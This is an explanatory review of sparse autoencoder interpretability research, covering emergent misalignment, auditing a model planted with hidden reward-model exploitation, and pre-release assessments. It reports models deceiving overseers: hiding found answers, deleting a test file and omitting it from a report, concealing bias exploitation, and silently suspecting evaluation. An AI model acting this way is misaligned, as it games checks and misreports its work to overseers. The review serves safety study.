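
Whether Sonnet itself represents the bridge as a single feature is less clear. Five latents fired most strongly on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge". One was for the bridge itself, and the others were for the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Sonnet might store the bridge separately from all of these. Or it might combine "bridge", "San Francisco" and "landmark", and the autoencoder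 might have given that common combination its own latent to reduce the L1 penalty. In either case, the latent would respond to photographs and translations, and turning it up would make Sonnet talk about the bridge.

Feature splitting raises the same doubt. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The training loss doesn't identify which level of detail Sonnet uses.

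Most of these results confirm that Sonnet represents concepts the researchers were already looking for. Templeton and colleagues found the latents for deception, flattery, biological weapons and other safety topics mainly by giving Sonnet a prompt on the topic and seeing which latents activated. They say they have not shown that any of these latents are useful for safety. Outside groups cannot repeat the experiments because Anthropic has not released Sonnet's weights.

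### GPT-4 and the price of an imperfect copy

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead. The team achieved this by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

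Their main result was about scaling. On GPT-4, the reconstruction error followed a formula in the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k:

error ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means the copy is no better than always giving the average activation. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,000 latents and 0.23 for one of 16 million. The second term does not depend on the number of latents, n, so adding more could never bring the error below about 0.18.

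The team had not been sure such a floor would exist. They suggest that part of the activation may be noise or have some other structure, possibly a dense part of the code. But the floor comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond any dictionary they trained, so it is only a hint. They also found that a larger subject model needs more latents to reach the same error.

Replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-latent autoencoder's imperfect copies worsened GPT-4's predictions to about the level of a model trained with 10% of its computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the more common scale, which compares this damage with the damage from switching the activations off, a baseline that is easy to beat.

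The team also tested whether single latents could detect known properties of text, such as its language or sentiment, using 61 labelled data sets. The best latents beat the individual axes of the residual stream, but those axes are a weak baseline because they have no special meaning. This test, too, covered only concepts that somebody had already chosen. Many of GPT-4's latents still had mixed meanings when the researchers looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. Outsiders can browse the latents in a viewer that OpenAI published, but they cannot rerun the experiments without access to GPT-4.

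### A persona behind bad advice

The strongest case that sparse autoencoders have led to a discovery comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Researchers already knew about the effect but not what inside the model caused it.

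In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They then tried steering with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent.

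The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth out of 2.1 million. In ordinary text, it fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Several of the other nine latents represented sarcasm. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that rewarding bad advice about cars makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice and also behave badly in other ways.

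The increase in the toxic persona latent also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The team had ranked the latents partly by their increase in nine of those misaligned models, which makes this result less impressive. But comparing the original GPT-4o with just one misaligned version still put the same latents at the top of the ranking.

When models were trained on a mix of good and bad data, the latent became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The team sees the latent's increased activity as a possible early warning. It could also be a false alarm, because the model with 5% bad data passed the tests, and nobody has shown that it would misbehave elsewhere.

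Some independent support comes from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, not from an autoencoder. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, versions of the model that had learned to give bad advice sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or a similar character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews work by other groups, who found that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction in their activations. It also extracts a persona direction from a model before any harmful training and compares its effects with those of matched random directions.

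This work supports the persona as a concept, though not the exact latent that OpenAI found. It also weakens the case that finding the persona required an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues say the autoencoder helped them find it faster than simpler methods would have, but they don't report a measured comparison. They also accept that this was an easy case, because the harmful training was short and they already knew the misbehaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. In a partial test without those questions, they ranked latents only by how much their activation rose on the training data. The toxic persona latent and three of the sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100, so a patient auditor could perhaps have found them by reading the latents' labels.

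Outside researchers can now try such experiments on large open models, because there are public dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. They can test a published label on the same latent, though releasing a dictionary does not itself discover or confirm anything.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

A latent can be real and readable but still useless in practice if a simpler method does the same job. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, in which ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than detectors built from latents. The probes also did better on kinds of request that were absent from their training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it later released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for newer models.

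This is partly to be expected. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. A probe on the activation itself should therefore be hard to beat when there are plenty of clean labelled examples. Latents have a better chance when good examples are scarce, because choosing among a few readable latents is easier than fitting thousands of weights.

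Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tested those conditions on Gemma 2 9B. In their first experiments, probes built on latents showed some advantages when data were scarce. Across data sets and training sizes, these probes beat the other methods 27% of the time, which could still make them worth using alongside those methods.

A fuller study in 2025 found little support for that hope. It covered scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average across data sets, ordinary logistic regression beat the latents in all four conditions. When an automatic procedure chose the best method for each data set, adding latents to the options did not consistently improve results. Simple methods also revealed faults in the data, such as wrong labels and misleading correlations, about as well as latents did.

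AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well steering methods make a model include a given concept in its answer while keeping the answer fluent and still following the user's instructions. On Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They argue that the poor result had much to do with how people chose and labelled the latents. They report that, with better selection and labels, performance is comparable to that of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. Their explanation makes sense because the latent that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it.

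The reply supports steering with latents more than it supports the usual way of finding them. Someone who picks a latent from a public dictionary because its label sounds right may still get poor results. Even if latents matched LoRA, they would not be the best way to steer, because prompting beat fine-tuning in the original benchmark.

All three sets of negative results come from models far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. A large model may have more concepts that are hard to reach by prompting, or cleaner directions for a dictionary to find. But probes also have more information to use in a large model, so there is no obvious reason to expect autoencoders to outperform them there.

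### Looking for what nobody thought of

Defenders of the method have a better answer. They argue that these tests use it for the wrong job, because each test starts with a named concept and a sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody has named yet.

Templeton and colleagues had already made this argument in 2024. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it happens once and yields millions of directions, whereas each probe needs its own set of examples. In a few cases, they built probes from the same few examples they had used to find a latent, by subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most of the directions failed to steer Sonnet as intended. The team limits this claim to cases with very few examples, and using a few hundred might well have reversed the result.

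They also point to the Othello models. Researchers first looked for black and white discs, but the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Training a probe for black discs meant guessing how the network represented the board, and that guess was wrong. Training an autoencoder requires no such guess, but it does assume that few features are active at once, which is a poor fit for a crowded Othello board.

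The team's best example in Sonnet itself came from asking the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this on request, but Sonnet replied that it had. The team noticed that a latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. When they increased its activation, Sonnet repeated the word and replied that it could not forget things.

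As a discovery, this is only suggestive, because turning up a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. The intervention therefore does not show that anything like a conflict lay behind the original false claim. To settle that, someone would need to use the conflict latent's activity to predict when Sonnet will make such claims on new prompts. The persona latents come closer to a real discovery because other groups found a similar direction with other methods.

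### An audit with a planted answer

A fair test of the discovery argument is to hide something in a model and see who can find it. Anthropic built such a test from Claude Haiku 3.5, which belongs to its smallest line of models. Researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described an academic study that had supposedly found 52 biases in all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor wins by working out that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

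In earlier experiments, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented documents in that data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

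They repeated the audit with a new tool, a natural language autoencoder, which also rebuilds activations but passes them through ordinary text instead of a list of latents. One copy of the subject model receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step drifted into garbled text. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

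In this version of the test, neither kind of autoencoder was trained on the invented documents. Agents could find the root cause when they had a natural language autoencoder and could chat with the model, even without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any of the conditions. They gave the agents latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no latent for the idea that connected those biases.

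The sparse autoencoder clearly failed at the job its defenders say it is for, though the comparison was not quite even. The natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it already had the invented study in its weights. The sparse autoencoder learned its dictionary from generic text that never mentioned the study. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, so the advantage is legitimate. But it makes the result better evidence about how the two tools compare in practice than about whether Haiku's activations contained a sparse feature for the idea.

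The natural language autoencoder's results also depended on the choice of layer. When it was trained on a later layer, its output named particular biases but never the overall idea. It gave no benefit when the agents could search the text used in the first stage of training, because they found the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model" or something similar.

### How Anthropic uses the two tools together

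Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the appeal of its new tool by saying that the results of older ones "don't speak for themselves". An expert has to interpret a list of active latents, but anyone can read the paragraph that the new tool writes. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these paragraphs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce it. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

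They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them with other methods, including sparse autoencoders. In one case, they rigged a calculator to give Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. To check this without relying on a language model's prose, the researchers traced which latents had contributed to the reply. A latent for numbers ending in 91 had been active while Opus was still reading the question, and it contributed more to the reply than a latent for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the calculator's result.

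In 2026, Anthropic also used both tools in its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. The model once accidentally found the answers to a task and hid the fact. As it did so, latents for avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation and the rationalisation of theft were active, and the written descriptions were consistent with them. The cheating was already visible in the model's written reasoning, but the latents added evidence about how the model represented it.

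In another episode, the two tools gave different results. The model had instructions to fix some failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. A latent related to knowingly breaking rules fired at that point. On about 10% of the tokens, the written descriptions also referred to how a grader would judge the work, but no latent for graders appeared. Anthropic is inclined to believe the descriptions and suspects its dictionary was too small to have learned the concept.

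That fits the pattern in Sonnet, where rare concepts had no latents, and means an auditor cannot treat a missing latent as reassurance. But the grader in the descriptions might also have been a guess based on the prompt, which mentioned rewards. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader changed the model's behavior.

For concepts chosen in advance, the assessment mostly relied on methods other than latents, a choice the negative results support. Anthropic used the written descriptions and a simple probe to measure how often the model suspected it was being tested. It found some sign of this awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, and the model usually did not mention it. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, the figure was roughly 0.3%. To study the effects of this awareness, Anthropic subtracted directions built from pairs of contrasting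 prompts instead of using latents.

Sparse autoencoders have a lasting advantage over natural language autoencoders because they need less computation. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, and using it to read a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. Even for Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training one took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run their tool on every token while training a large model. A sparse autoencoder or a probe needs only a small, fixed calculation per activation, so it might be able to monitor all of them.

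## Whether reliability improves with the size of the model

The clearest failures of sparse autoencoders come from toy networks, and the best-known successes come from Claude and GPT-4. Researchers ran different tests on the two groups, so this contrast does not show that the method is more reliable on larger models. There is a theoretical reason to expect reliability to improve with size. Several studies have now each run the same test on models of different sizes, and most of their results show either no change with size or no consistent trend. The one clear improvement may be due to the models rather than the autoencoders.

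### The argument from scale

The failures seen in small models should fade as models grow if three premises hold. The first is that larger language models represent more concepts than smaller ones. The second is that the additional concepts are mostly rare, because even a small model has room for the common ones. The third is that a sparse autoencoder is more reliable when a smaller share of the features is active at once.

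Suppose a small model represents 10,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens, so about 100 are active at a time. A larger model keeps these and adds 990,000 more, each active on one token in 10,000, so about 199 are active at a time. The share of features active at once falls from 1% to 0.02%. The larger model's representation is therefore sparser, which brings it closer to what sparse autoencoders assume.

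However, the number of active features has doubled, and the original 10,000 still occur together as often as before. The small model's code needs about 920 dimensions and the large model's about 3,400, by the formula given earlier for a sparse search. Larger models are wider, so they may well have enough dimensions. But a fault that common features cause in the small model can persist in the large one.

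For composed latents, the prediction depends on which concepts occur together. By the earlier arithmetic, a latent for a pair of the common features in the example saves 0.29% of their L1 penalty if the two are independent. The saving for two independent rare features is only 0.003%, so accidental combinations should disappear. But related concepts are not independent. If one rare concept is present in half of the cases where another is, the saving is about 15%, the same as for two independent features that are each on half the time, so increasing the model's size would not by itself remove composed latents for related concepts.

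Separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder should agree more in larger models if a sparser code leaves fewer dictionaries that fit equally well. This assumes the dictionary grows with the model. If two runs each picked 16,000 features at random from a million, they would share only 1.6% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement on Llama 3 8B than on Pythia-160M, but the dictionary for Llama was also four times as wide.

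Heap and colleagues found similar label scores for trained and random transformers in a comparison that went up to 6.9 billion parameters. These scores do not support the prediction that the gap over random controls also widens with model size. The reason to expect a wider gap is that a larger trained model has learned more that a random one lacks.

### What gets harder with size

The same premises also give reasons to doubt that reliability improves with size. Dictionaries miss rare concepts most often, as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did, and larger models may add mostly rare concepts.

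Rare concepts also need more training data. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, a classical method worked well with about a hundred appearances of each concept. If the same holds for language models, a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would need about a billion tokens of training data.

Sparse autoencoders may also add less to larger models, if those models' neurons are already readable. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested a version of this idea on transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. They looked for latents whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, such latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary at 1 billion parameters, 8.9%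 at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 37.1% at 27 billion. These latents also fired more often than others, so they accounted for 58% of all latent activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in neuron-like latents to the number of neurons, which grows with the model while the transcoder's width stays the same. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a layer of the largest model has about three times as many neurons as a layer of the smallest, but the share of neuron-like latents across all layers rose almost fivefold, from 3.6% to 17.7%.

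If autoencoders behave the same way, a dictionary for a large model mostly repeats what the neurons already show, though it can still add specific concepts. When the researchers looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on its phrase in its top passage 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Neurons can also be competitive in smaller models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this for models with two to nine billion parameters.

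### Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters

Testing the argument requires comparable dictionaries for models of very different sizes. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides them for five Gemma 3 models, which span a hundredfold range in size. Its residual-stream autoencoders combine the Matryoshka design with JumpReLU thresholds. They come in several widths, including 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and with an L0 of about 10 to 20, 30 to 60, or 60 to 150.

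Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used these dictionaries to compare models' concepts with people's. They took words from classic psychology experiments on categories such as birds and recorded which latents were active for each word. They scored the similarity of two words as the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. They then grouped the words by similarity and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For comparison, they also grouped the words by the angles between the model's raw activations.

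The table gives the score at each model's best layer, using the dictionaries with the highest L0.

| Gemma 3 model | Dimensions | Latents per dimension in the narrow dictionary | Raw activations | 16,384 latents | 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 640 | 26 | 0.471 | 0.421 | 0.463 |
| 1 billion | 1,152 | 14 | 0.488 | 0.456 | 0.470 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 6 | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.432 |
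| 12 billion | 3,840 | 4 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.409 |
| 27 billion | 5,376 | 3 | 0.397 | 0.439 | 0.444 |

Neither dictionary shows a steady trend with model size. The narrow one scores below the raw activations in the two smallest models and above them in the three largest, mainly because the raw activations' score fell by 0.074 between the smallest model and the largest, while the dictionary's rose by only 0.018. This change is therefore weaker support for the argument from scale than it appears. At every size, the latents also failed to reproduce people's judgements of which members of a category are typical, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

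A second test measured stability. Bolik and colleagues took a noun such as "shovel", put up to five adjectives in front of it, and counted how many of the latents active on the noun alone switched off. Typically 20% to 60% did, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and latents for the object should mostly stay on. More switched off as adjectives were added, and with a single adjective the share levelled off at around 50% in the deeper layers. The pattern was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

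A composed latent for "yellow shovel" would cause such losses if it replaced the latent for "shovel". Absorption would also cause them, although dictionaries without the Matryoshka design, on other models, lost latents at similar rates. Some of the losses may also be correct, because the model may process a noun differently after an adjective. The category test measures agreement with people and the adjective test measures stability, but neither shows whether the latents match the features that Gemma uses.

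### Labels that fail in Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found a clearer change with size. Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 models, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20.

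The test used latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian rewording of it, and whose public label described a topic or meaning. A latent that tracks its concept should also fire on the Serbian version. The table shows how often these latents did not, averaged over the two Serbian alphabets. The same language model generated all the labels.

| Depth in the network | 1 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
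|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 13.8% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| About half | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| About two thirds | 36.8% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| About 85% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

In the deepest layer tested, the largest model's miss rate was half the smallest model's. At half depth, the improvement stopped at 12 billion parameters. At a quarter depth, the smallest model did best.

The improvement in the deep layers may have little to do with the autoencoders. A model with one billion parameters is probably worse at Serbian than one with 27 billion. If it does not represent a concept when processing the Serbian sentence, a latent that stays inactive correctly reflects the model's activation. The results for other languages fit this explanation, because reliability hardly changed in the languages that were most common even in the small model's training data. At the same depth, the latents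 missed 5.9%, 10.0% and 7.9% of reworded English sentences as size increased, and 14.1%, 13.6% and 12.9% of the original Russian ones.

The gap between the alphabets did not close in the larger models. Latents missed Cyrillic more often than Latin by between 8 and 9.4 percentage points in all three models. The ratio of the two miss rates rose from 1.18 in the smallest model to 1.36 in the largest because both rates fell while the difference between them changed little.

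The study also tests the latents' labels more than the latents themselves. Karne inspected 60 misses from the largest model and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the latent had fired on English and Russian sentences that did not contain the concept, so its failure to fire in Serbian was not the main problem.

### A flaw that costs more in larger models

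Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared two encoders on three sizes of Qwen3. If the reading direction w has length one, an ordinary encoder's reading before any shift is

w · x = ‖x‖ cos θ

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation and θ is its angle to w. A long activation therefore raises the readings of many latents at once. Most current transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer reads it, so the model itself largely ignores the length. The new encoder uses ‖x‖ᵃ cos θ and lets training choose a. The ordinary encoder corresponds to a = 1, but training settled near 0.26.

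On Qwen3-8B, the two versions reconstructed activations equally well. But when the researchers picked the single best latent for each of eight labelled tasks, such as identifying a text's language, the new version averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for the ordinary one. Many of the ordinary version's latents fired mainly on long activations.

In a shorter training run on all three sizes, the new encoder's advantage, averaged over three dictionary widths and three seeds, was 5.3 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 11.7 at four billion and 9.2 at eight billion. The choice of encoder mattered more in the two larger models than in the smallest, whereas one might expect it to matter less as models grow if larger models were easier to decompose. However, these differences do not show how well either encoder does, and the test covers only concepts that people had already labelled.

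Naihin and Stambler attribute the pattern to the width of the subject model, but their result on Gemma-2-2B fits this poorly. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, between the smallest Qwen3 model (2,048) and the middle one (2,560), but its advantage was only 3.4 points, lower than for either. Some other difference between the two model families must matter too.

### Why sizes are hard to compare

A dictionary of fixed width becomes smaller relative to the subject model as the model grows. In Gemma 3, the narrow dictionaries fall from 26 latents per dimension in the smallest model to three in the largest. This puts the larger models at a disadvantage, so similar scores across model sizes could hide a real improvement. In the table of category scores, the closest match in latents per dimension is between the smallest model's narrow dictionary, at 26, and the largest model's wide one, at 49. They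 score 0.421 and 0.444, which is still a small difference.

Some tests are unfair even when the dictionary is scaled with the model. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 30% of a transcoder's latents recurred in another run when it had 32,000 latents, but only 2% when it had a million. A researcher who widened the dictionary for a larger model could mistake such a drop for an effect of model size.

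L0 causes a similar problem. If a larger model has more features active at once, a fixed L0 makes its dictionary leave out or merge more of them. On Gemma 3 27B, lowering L0 from the highest range to the lowest cut the narrow dictionary's category score from 0.439 to 0.385, which is more than the difference between any two model sizes in the same column. But Huang and colleagues found that raising L0 made rare latents less stable under rewording.

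Comparing dictionaries trained for different lengths cannot isolate the effect of model size, because training length also affects the measures of reliability, some far more than others. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million activations raised the one-latent probe score only from 0.719 to 0.735 and the label score from 0.66 to 0.68, but raised the measured rate of absorption from 11% to 34%. The rare latents in Huang and colleagues' narrowest GPT-2 dictionary also became less stable with more training, staying active on 80% of reworded texts after 200,000 tokens and on 65% after 10 million. The early latents may have been more stable only because they were vaguer, and so harder to switch off.

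The choice of layer can matter more than size. In Karne's smallest model, the Serbian miss rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on depth. Layers are compared at the same relative depth by convention, but they may not serve the same function in both models. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single layer is the wrong choice even within one model, because the information needed for a prediction is at different depths for different tokens. They trained one dictionary on Llama 3.2 1B, using whichever layer seemed most important for each token. The model predicted better with the dictionary's reconstructions than with the original activations, but the procedure used the correct next token to choose the layer, which may have leaked part of the answer.

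Models differ in architecture and training as well as size. Naihin and Stambler's new encoder lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use an older way of rescaling activations. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click where a vision model's latent would fire on a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, latents scored 80 for a small model trained on labelled images and 86 for a larger one trained the same way. Both dictionaries had ten latents per dimension, so relative width did not confound the comparison. But four models of the larger size trained in other ways scored only 71 to 80, so the training method made at least as much difference as size.

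### The link that remains untested

None of these comparisons across sizes measured how dense the models' codes are. Bolik and colleagues, who compared sizes of Gemma 3, varied density only in a toy test with invented data. They set each feature to be on 20% of the time, presented features alone and in pairs, and checked whether each pair activated the latents that its two members activated separately. With enough latents, the pairs mostly did, and results were similar when features were on less or more often.

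In inneratom-ai's measurements of Gemma 3, the larger models needed a smaller share of their feed-forward neurons per token, which could reflect a sparser code. In a separate study, the dictionaries' category scores barely changed over the same range of model sizes. This is only weak evidence against the argument from scale, because the dictionaries describe the residual stream, not those neurons, and agreement with human categories is a poor measure of whether they found the right features.

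Researchers have often used sparse autoencoders on large models, but they have not tested whether larger models' codes are sparser and whether that makes the dictionaries more accurate. They could test this by training models of several sizes on artificial text with known concepts, controlling how often those concepts occur together. They would first have to check that each model had learned the concepts as separate features. They could then give every dictionary the same number of latents per dimension, tune L0 separately for each model, and count composed latents. Varying size and density one at a time would separate their effects.
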